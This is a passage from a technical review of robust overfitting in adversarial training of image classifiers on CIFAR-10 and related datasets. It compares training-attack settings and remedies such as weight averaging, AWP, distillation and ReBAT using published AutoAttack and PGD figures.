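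| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD-10 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Early-stopped, increases at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Early-stopped, increases at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| Early-stopped, increases at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

The method raises clean accuracy by three to four points. Robust accuracy falls by less than one point under PGD-10 but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so the claim of equal robustness depends on the weaker attack. The runs also ended only ten epochs after the first learning-rate cut, which left little time for robust overfitting to develop.

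Differences of this size are meaningful only within one set-up. In the same study, changing only the weight penalty raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, more than any of these changes to the attack did.

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) uses a related curriculum that stops PGD based on convergence rather than misclassification. PGD stops once the first-order stationary condition, the measure that Li and colleagues later used to detect unstable TRADES runs, falls below a threshold. The threshold drops during training, so the network trains on poorly converged attacks first and well-converged ones later.

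Wang and colleagues cite the study by Pang and colleagues as evidence that curricula of this kind hardly help under AutoAttack. That study tested friendly adversarial training and a budget that rose from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs, which changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. It did not test the convergence rule, so it does not show whether that rule helps under AutoAttack.

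### Training at a larger budget than the test budget

A network can train at 12/255 even if the test budget is 8/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 12/255, so the worst loss at 12/255 is at least as high as the worst loss at 8/255. Reducing the worst loss at 12/255 therefore also limits the worst loss at 8/255, at least on the training images.

Gowal and colleagues tried slightly stronger attacks throughout training. They used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, chose checkpoints using validation images, and tested at a perturbation radius of 8/255 with Auto-PGD and MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn. Some runs added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images.

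| Training method and budget | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean with extra images (%) | Robust with extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| PGD, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| PGD, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |

With a training budget of 9.6/255, PGD training gains one point of robustness and nearly matches TRADES. The standard deviation over ten baseline runs was 0.23 points, so the gain is probably real. With extra images, the gain shrinks to 0.36 points, which is close to the noise. Ten steps of 2/255 still cover the range of 19.2/255, so the larger budget needed no extra computation. TRADES did not improve in the same way at larger budgets, perhaps because its penalty already controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

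Wang and colleagues made larger changes to the training attack, but only after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. The earlier PGD-20 results showed that robust overfitting shrank as the perturbation budget grew. Accuracy under AutoAttack and on clean images better indicates whether the change is worthwhile. All these figures come from weight-averaged networks tested at 8/255.

| Budget and steps after the cut | AutoAttack, best to final (%) | Clean, best to final (%) | Extra computation over 200 epochs (%) |
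|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 10 steps | 49.89 to 43.83 | 83.50 to 84.94 | 0 |
| 10/255, 12 steps | 50.89 to 46.13 | 80.66 to 82.48 | 9 |
| 12/255, 15 steps | 50.99 to 47.66 | 78.17 to 80.25 | 23 |
| 14/255, 17 steps | 50.28 to 48.53 | 73.92 to 76.70 | 32 |
| 16/255, 20 steps | 49.58 to 48.53 | 69.51 to 73.11 | 45 |

The last column counts gradient computations, including those for the weight updates.

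Training with a budget of 12/255 produces the most robust best checkpoint, 1.1 points above the baseline's, but lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points. A budget of 10/255 achieves most of that gain and lowers clean accuracy by only 2.8 points. At 16/255, the best checkpoint is slightly less robust than the baseline's, but the final checkpoint is 4.7 points more robust than the baseline's final one, so the larger budget still prevents most of the decline in robustness between the best and final checkpoints.

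The early-stopped baseline reaches 49.89% robust accuracy, higher than any of the final networks, and its clean accuracy is higher than that of almost all of them. Saving the best checkpoint therefore gives most of the benefit without changing the budget. A larger budget makes more sense for a run that has to continue to the end.

The benefit also shrinks when another method has already dealt with robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor and penalises differences between the network's predictions and those of its weight-averaged copy. ReBAT++ also raises the training budget to 10/255 after the cut. On a 34-layer Wide ResNet, with the other ReBAT settings unchanged, the larger budget raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack only from 54.78% to 54.80% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.25% to 81.65%.

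### Is 8/255 already too strong for CIFAR-10?

Xing, Song and Cheng asked in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training* (2022) whether the standard budget is too large for current networks. They looked for a critical budget ε* below which adversarial training behaves much like ordinary training and above which it behaves differently.

The theory covers linear regression with d input values, n examples and an attack limited by Euclidean length. It puts ε* on the order of √(d/n), because noise in the data already moves the learned weights about √(d/n) from their true values. The attack adds a penalty that moves them by an amount of order ε. If ε is much smaller than √(d/n), this shift is negligible compared with the one from noise, and both kinds of training follow nearly the same path.

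Deep networks have no such formula, so Xing and colleagues instead define ε* as the largest budget at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than an ordinarily trained network's test loss on clean images. The table gives their results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each network tested at its training budget.

| Budget | Training loss under attack | Test loss under attack | Test accuracy under attack (%) |
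|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0761 | 0.1837 | 94.05 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.1802 | 0.2937 | 89.77 |
| 1/255 | 0.2148 | 0.3710 | 87.23 |
| 2/255 | 0.3411 | 0.5218 | 81.01 |

The training loss passes 0.1837 at a budget just above 0.5/255, so the usual budget of 8/255 is about 16 times the critical budget, ε*. For 34-layer Wide ResNets, ε* was 1.1/255 at width factors of both 1 and 10. It was 1.0/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9/255 on SVHN, both also below 8/255. TRADES raised ε* only to 0.7/255 on CIFAR-10.

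Other measurements also support a gradual departure. At a budget of 0.5/255, the clean and adversarially trained networks lay in the same low region of the clean loss surface, but at 2/255 and 8/255 the adversarially trained network moved out of it. After epoch 101, the generalization gap grew mildly at budgets up to 1/255 and more at larger budgets. FGSM training did not collapse until the budget reached 8/255, well above ε*.

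So 8/255 is too strong if the aim is for adversarial training to be as well behaved as ordinary training. But a network trained at 0.5/255 would learn little about resisting attacks at 8/255, and Xing and colleagues call ε* a diagnosis rather than a rule for choosing the budget. Dataset size shows why, since ε* rose from 0.5/255 to 3.3/255 when the training set was cut from 50,000 images to 10,000, and nobody would expect less data to make a network more robust. The benchmark is easier to meet with less data because the clean test loss is higher.

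### Setting a loss target instead of a budget

Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget become easier for the network to resist as training continues. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) instead fixes the loss that the attack should reach and adjusts the budget to reach it.

A linear classifier with two classes shows the difference. Let m be the score in favour of the correct class on the clean image, and suppose each 1/255 of budget lowers it by 0.2. With a budget of b/255, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−(m − 0.2b))). To reach a target loss of 1.5, the attack has to lower the score to −1.25, which requires b = (m + 1.25)/0.2.

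| Clean score m | Loss at a fixed budget of 8/255 | Budget needed for a loss of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 11.2/255 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 16.2/255 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 21.2/255 |

As the network becomes more confident, the loss falls by almost four-fifths under the fixed budget, while the loss target nearly doubles the budget and keeps the image from becoming easy. If fitting the training images closely causes robust overfitting, a loss target should reduce it, and the 2022 paper reports that it does. A higher target should also shift the balance from clean accuracy towards robustness. A small network would automatically get a smaller budget than a large one.

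Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a partly adaptive budget, changing it only for low-loss images and fixing the new value in advance. Their results support the idea of attacking well-learned images harder, but they did not test a budget that keeps adjusting.

The budget has no built-in upper limit, and the images the network classifies most confidently would get the largest perturbations, which could change their apparent class. An implementation would need to cap the budget and use more attack steps as the budget grows, so that the attack can cover the allowed range.

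### Maximising a margin instead of cross-entropy

The training attack usually maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. The input with the highest cross-entropy isn't always one that the network gets wrong. Suppose an attack on a ten-class network can reach two points:

| | Correct class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
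| Point A | 30% | 8% | 1.20 | yes |
| Point B | 40% | 50% | 0.92 | no |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects A, even though B causes an error. It would select B if it instead maximized the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes BETA (best targeted attack), a training method built on this observation. For each wrong class, BETA searches for the alteration that most favours that class over the correct one. It then trains on whichever of these alterations has the largest margin, still using cross-entropy for the weight update. BETA reportedly achieves robustness comparable to that of ordinary PGD training, without robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 it requires nine searches per image, so with ten steps per search, an update takes 91 gradient computations instead of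 the 11 needed for ordinary PGD training.

An earlier experiment by Gowal and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They changed only the loss that the training attack maximises, not the loss used to update the weights. They tested each network with PGD-40 on the margin, then with their stronger set of attacks. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without extra images.

| Training method | Loss in the training attack | Clean (%) | PGD-40 on the margin (%) | Stronger attacks (%) |
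|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 |
| PGD | margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 |
| PGD | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 |
| TRADES | margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 |
| TRADES | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 |

Margin training has the highest accuracy under PGD-40 on the margin loss, the kind of attack used in training, but scores two points lower than cross-entropy training under the stronger attacks. With extra images, its accuracy fell from 61.53% under PGD-40 to 55.18% under the stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues attribute this drop to gradient masking. TRADES reduced the problem but did not remove it.

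This result doesn't test BETA directly. A single search on the margin targets whichever wrong class has the highest score at each step, so it can miss a better perturbation towards another class. BETA searches towards every wrong class, which should make its training attack more reliable. Still, the result means that a flat robustness curve under PGD isn't enough to show that a margin-based method has removed robust overfitting. Both the best and final checkpoints need testing with AutoAttack.

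### The settings compared

The table shows changes relative to PGD-10 training at 8/255 in the same study. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack or the similar set of attacks used by Gowal and colleagues. A dash marks a missing comparison.

| Setting | Effect on robust overfitting | Best robust accuracy (points) | Clean accuracy at that checkpoint (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten steps | – | no significant gain | – | one more gradient per step |
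| Running averages in batch normalisation | – | −0.3 to +0.2 | +0.9 to +1.9 | none |
| Stopping soon after misclassification | – | −1.9 to −2.6 | +3.2 to +4.0 | fewer steps |
| 9.6/255 throughout | – | +1.0 | −1.3 | none |
| 12/255 after the learning-rate cut | fall shrinks from 6.1 to 3.3 points | +1.1 | −5.3 | 23% more computation |
| 16/255 after the learning-rate cut | fall shrinks from 6.1 to 1.1 points | −0.3 | −14.0 | 45% more computation |
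| Loss target | reported to prevent it | – | depends on the target | more steps as the budget grows |
| Margin, single search | – | −2.0 | +0.3 | none |
| Margin, one search per wrong class (BETA) | reported to prevent it | – | – | about eight times the computation |

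## Which other remedies work, and by how much?

Several remedies almost eliminate the fall in robust accuracy after the best checkpoint. Early stopping already avoids most of that loss, so a remedy is more useful if it also raises the best robust accuracy. In a 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading remedies raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack by two to four percentage points. They ran the comparison to test their own method, ReBAT, which ranked first.

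### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which training never updates directly. After each update to the trained weights θ, the averaged weights θ′ become

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

where τ (tau) is usually 0.999. Only the averaged copy is used for testing. It tends to lie in a flatter region of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

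Older weights soon fade from the average. With about 390 updates per epoch, the current average makes up 68% of the average one epoch later, 14% after five epochs and 2% after ten. So once the trained network starts to overfit, the averaged one later does too. In the 2023 comparison, averaging raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.5% to 49.9%, but the final accuracy was only 43.8%.

Other researchers have also found that averaging raises peak robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* cites the 2026 FastAT benchmark, in which averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49% at the selected checkpoints. The gain is larger than in 2023, partly because plain PGD training did worse under the benchmark's settings.

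### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) searches for flat regions directly. It adds a second attack, on the weights, to the min-max objective:

min over θ of max over v of E { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) }

Here v is a small shift in the weights. AWP computes the gradient at the shifted weights but applies the update to the original ones.

Suppose a network could settle at either of two minima, with losses of 0.1 + 100w² and 0.3 + 2w², where w is the distance from the minimum. Ordinary training favours the first, because its loss at the minimum is 0.1 rather than 0.3. If adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weight by 0.1, the losses become 1.10 and 0.32, so training favours the second, flatter minimum. Memorising individual training images tends to make the loss surface sharper, and AWP penalises that sharpness.

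### Softening the labels

Distillation trains a network, the student, to match the predictions of another network, the teacher. A typical loss is

(1 − λ) · L(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x′) ‖ t(x′) )

where x′ is the altered image, f and t are the student's and teacher's predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The teacher's probabilities replace part of the one-hot label, which discourages overconfidence. The version in the 2023 comparison, by Chen and colleagues, uses one adversarially trained teacher and one ordinary teacher, along with weight averaging.

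Temporal ensembling needs no teacher. It is the running-average penalty from Dong and colleagues' test of overconfident labels.

### The 2023 comparison

Wang and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with every method except minimum-loss training with weight perturbation (Yu and colleagues, 2022), whose results they copied from the original paper. For the other methods, they chose the best checkpoint by its PGD-20 score on 1,000 validation images.

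| Method | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) | Gain in best accuracy over PGD (points) | Fall (points) | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.51 | 42.31 | – | 5.20 | 81.61 | 132 |
| TRADES | 48.09 | 46.40 | 0.58 | 1.69 | 80.45 | – |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 2.38 | 6.06 | 83.50 | 132 |
| Distillation with averaging | 49.82 | 49.37 | 2.31 | 0.45 | 84.06 | 290 |
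| Temporal ensembling | 50.12 | 49.09 | 2.61 | 1.03 | 82.04 | – |
| AWP | 50.09 | 49.85 | 2.58 | 0.24 | 81.11 | 143 |
| Minimum loss with weight perturbation | 50.70 | 50.32 | 3.19 | 0.38 | – | 353 |
| Averaging with CutMix | 49.67 | 49.59 | 2.16 | 0.08 | 80.24 | 169 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | 3.62 | −0.09 | 81.86 | 136 |

The time for distillation includes training both teachers.

ReBAT's final network has 8.9 points higher robust accuracy than the final network from plain PGD training. A higher peak accounts for 3.6 of those points, and avoiding the decline after the peak accounts for the other 5.3. Early stopping also avoids most of that decline in plain PGD training, so ReBAT's advantage over an early-stopped network is less than four points. Weight averaging only raises the peak, while AWP also reduces the decline.

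The best results for weight averaging, distillation, temporal ensembling and AWP lie within 0.3 points of one another, and the table gives no error bars, so the differences between them mean little. ReBAT leads AWP by about one point. However, Wang and colleagues chose ReBAT's settings for each network and dataset and ran most competing remedies with their originally published settings, which may have favoured ReBAT.

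The same comparison covered a larger network and two harder datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The figures are AutoAttack accuracy at the best and final checkpoints.

| Method | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 (%) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (%) | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.94 to 45.87 | 24.84 to 19.80 | 17.29 to 14.19 |
| Weight averaging | 52.65 to 46.34 | 25.83 to 20.51 | 19.47 to 15.56 |
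| Distillation with averaging | 53.59 to 53.55 | 25.66 to 25.65 | 19.46 to 19.51 |
| Temporal ensembling | 52.88 to 50.56 | 25.84 to 24.99 | 18.02 to 16.13 |
| AWP | 53.32 to 53.38 | 25.16 to 25.01 | 18.12 to 18.07 |
| ReBAT | 54.78 to 54.80 | 27.60 to 27.29 | 20.54 to 19.79 |

ReBAT has the highest peak in all three columns. The order of the other remedies varies across the columns. AWP raises the peak on CIFAR-100 by only 0.3 points.

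Later evidence supports the older remedies better than it supports ReBAT. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) lists AutoAttack results for PGD training, TRADES, AWP, distillation and temporal ensembling on the same kind of network, all within 0.6 points of the 2023 figures. Neither that table nor the quoted FastAT results include ReBAT, so the only support for its lead is still its authors' own experiments.

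### How PGD scores change the ranking

Under PGD-20, minimum-loss training with weight perturbation looks clearly best. AutoAttack removes its lead.

| Network and method | PGD-20, best (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 55.60 | 50.09 | 5.51 |
| ResNet-18, minimum loss | 58.48 | 50.70 | 7.78 |
| ResNet-18, ReBAT | 56.36 | 51.13 | 5.23 |
| Wide ResNet, AWP | 58.95 | 53.32 | 5.63 |
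| Wide ResNet, minimum loss | 64.73 | 54.65 | 10.08 |
| Wide ResNet, ReBAT | 59.59 | 54.78 | 4.81 |

On the Wide ResNet, the minimum-loss method leads ReBAT by 5.1 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 0.1 under AutoAttack. This may be because the method changes how training treats cross-entropy, the loss that PGD tries to raise. The method still improves robustness, since it beats plain PGD training by about three points under AutoAttack on both networks. Under PGD-20, that advantage is roughly twice as large on the ResNet-18 and nearly three times as large on the Wide ResNet.

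### The parts of ReBAT

Besides weight averaging and the smaller learning-rate cut, ReBAT uses a loss with a penalty for departing from the averaged copy:

L(f_θ(x′), y) + λ · KL( f_θ(x′) ‖ f_θ′(x′) )

The averaged copy acts as a teacher that needs no separate training. Improving the trained network in turn improves later averages. Wang and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-10, with weight averaging in every run:

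| Learning rate divided by | Penalty weight λ | AutoAttack, best to final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.89 to 43.83 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 10, then 60 after the second cut | 50.56 to 48.98 | 1.58 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50.81 to 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 51.13 to 51.22 | −0.09 |

The smaller cut and weight averaging provide most of the benefit. Adding the penalty raises the best accuracy by only 0.3 points and the final accuracy by 0.6, differences that could be noise. The penalty helps much more when used with the usual tenfold cut, removing about three-quarters of the fall.

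ReBAT takes about 3% more time per epoch than plain PGD training, but its robust accuracy peaks around epoch 170 instead of 110. Training that would otherwise stop soon after the first learning-rate cut therefore has to run longer.

Ramkumar and colleagues independently developed a similar combination. Every five epochs, their method resets a random 3.5% of the weights in the network's later layers, then continues training. It also keeps an averaged copy of the network and penalises differences between the network's predictions and the copy's on both clean and altered images. The table shows the results of adding these parts to PGD training one at a time.

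| Parts included | AutoAttack, best to final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 47.72 to 42.60 | 5.12 |
| Random resets | 47.72 to 44.63 | 3.09 |
| Random resets and averaging | 50.89 to 49.30 | 1.59 |
| Random resets, averaging and penalty | 51.37 to 51.28 | 0.09 |

Averaging accounts for most of the higher peak, and all three parts reduce the fall. These results support combining an averaged copy of the model with a penalty for departing from it, but they do not replicate ReBAT because the learning-rate schedule and the resets differ.

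### Why image augmentation began to help

In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup reduced robust overfitting but hardly raised the best robust accuracy. The following year, Rebuffi and colleagues showed that such augmentation helps more when combined with weight averaging.

They compare an averaged network to an ensemble of networks from different points in training. An ensemble works best when its members are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. For example, if three networks each misclassify a different third of the images, a majority vote gets every image right, but voting does not help if they all misclassify the same third. After the learning-rate cut, networks from plain adversarial training become less robust, which makes them poor candidates for averaging. Augmentation can keep their robustness steady while their individual predictions still vary.

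Rebuffi and colleagues tested mixup with and without weight averaging, using TRADES on a Wide ResNet. Without averaging, mixup prevented the decline in robust accuracy but reached a lower peak than ordinary random cropping. With averaging, mixup's robust accuracy kept rising and overtook that of cropping.

CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another, worked better, preventing the decline without lowering the peak. With averaging, it beat cropping by 3.06 points under a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, compared with 0.91 points for Mixup. The same explanation fits the runs with extra images, where averaging raised robust accuracy even though there was no robust overfitting.

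The benefit of adding CutMix to weight averaging depends on the network's size. In the 2023 comparison, it almost eliminated the fall on the ResNet-18 but did not raise the peak. On the Wide ResNet, it raised the peak from 52.65% to 55.11%, although accuracy then fell to 53.60%. Wang and colleagues attribute the ResNet-18 result to underfitting, because CutMix makes the training images harder to learn.

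Longer training helped ReBAT when combined with CutMix. Extending the ResNet-18 run from 200 to 500 epochs raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32%. With only averaging and CutMix, the same extension raised accuracy from 49.59% to 49.70%.

### When a robust teacher makes overfitting worse

Distillation can fail even with a highly robust teacher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces this failure to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student can match it only by memorising them.

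To find such images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each network at its peak robust accuracy. They counted an image as unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 of its networks misclassified the image under attack. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet. A large teacher can therefore be confident about images that a smaller student cannot learn.

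A two-class example shows what the teacher's confidence does. Let z be the student's score in favour of the correct class and q the probability that the teacher gives that class. The distillation loss is

q · ln(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − q) · ln(1 + e^z)

and its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − q, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the student's own probability for the correct class. Suppose the student finds no usable pattern in the image, so z = 0 and σ(z) = 0.5. A teacher with q = 0.5 gives a slope of zero, and the student has nothing to memorise. A teacher with q = 0.99 gives a slope of −0.49, almost the same as the −0.5 from a one-hot label. The student then has to raise z using noise specific to that image.

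Lee and Chung prove that this difference can determine whether a simplified two-layer student generalises. The student's robust test error approaches zero when the teacher is uncertain. If the teacher is confident, the student memorises noise that a test attack can exploit, and its robust test error is at least about one half. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect one feature and that the number of input values grows roughly with the square of the number of training examples, so, like the benign-overfitting theorem, it does not describe CIFAR-10 directly.

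Lee and Chung tested the cause more directly on real images, replacing up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting worsened with plain PGD training and with a confident teacher, but test robustness stayed stable with an uncertain teacher. This supports the view that fitting hard images causes much of the harm.

They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Entropy measures how evenly a teacher spreads probability over the classes, and the table gives each teacher's average entropy on the unlearnable images. The other figures are averages over the five methods.

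| Teacher's entropy | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) | Fall from the peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
| 1.882 | 85.10 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

The teachers also differ in architecture and training, so entropy may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern held across a wider collection of published robust networks, where the student's final robustness correlated positively with the teacher's entropy on hard images and negatively with the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy.

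This gives a way to choose a teacher with little compute. The hard images are those that one PGD-trained network misclassifies at its best checkpoint, and the preferred teacher is the one with the least confident predictions on them under attack. A network with the student's own architecture can also be a suitable teacher. In Lee and Chung's self-distillation runs, a teacher from the best checkpoint reduced overfitting, whereas one from the final checkpoint made it worse.

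### Other remedies from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues proposed parameter interpolation in 2025. It blends the weights at the end of each epoch with those from the previous epoch and, unlike ordinary weight averaging, continues training from the blended weights. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 48.80% on CIFAR-10, 26.09% on CIFAR-100 and 51.29% on SVHN, which beat the strongest of four competing methods by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 points respectively. The gap between its best and final checkpoints was small. The four competitors were PGD training, TRADES and two methods that treat training images differently according to how easily an attack fools the network. None used weight averaging, so the comparison does not show whether interpolation improves on that simpler method.

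*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) trains against the worst distribution of data close to the training set, rather than only the worst alteration of each image. With a ResNet-18, it reports a smaller gap between best and final robust accuracy than competing methods, including at perturbation budgets of 6/255, 10/255 and 12/255. The gap can shrink without the best accuracy rising, so this is weaker evidence of an improvement over early stopping than a higher best accuracy would be.

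Averaged weights can also rescue a network from catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the trained network's PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 updates, while a copy with averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. The proposed remedy is to check PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after every epoch and reset the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its previous best.

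The paper applies this check to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's output scores on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy, almost the same as PGD training with weight averaging, in about half the time. Four runs are too few to establish reliability, since by the paper's calculation the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. On one seed, a threshold of eight points gave 50.61% accuracy, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset an epoch later and gave only 7.94%. Resets did not keep plain FGSM training robust, because its averaged weights eventually lost their robustness too.
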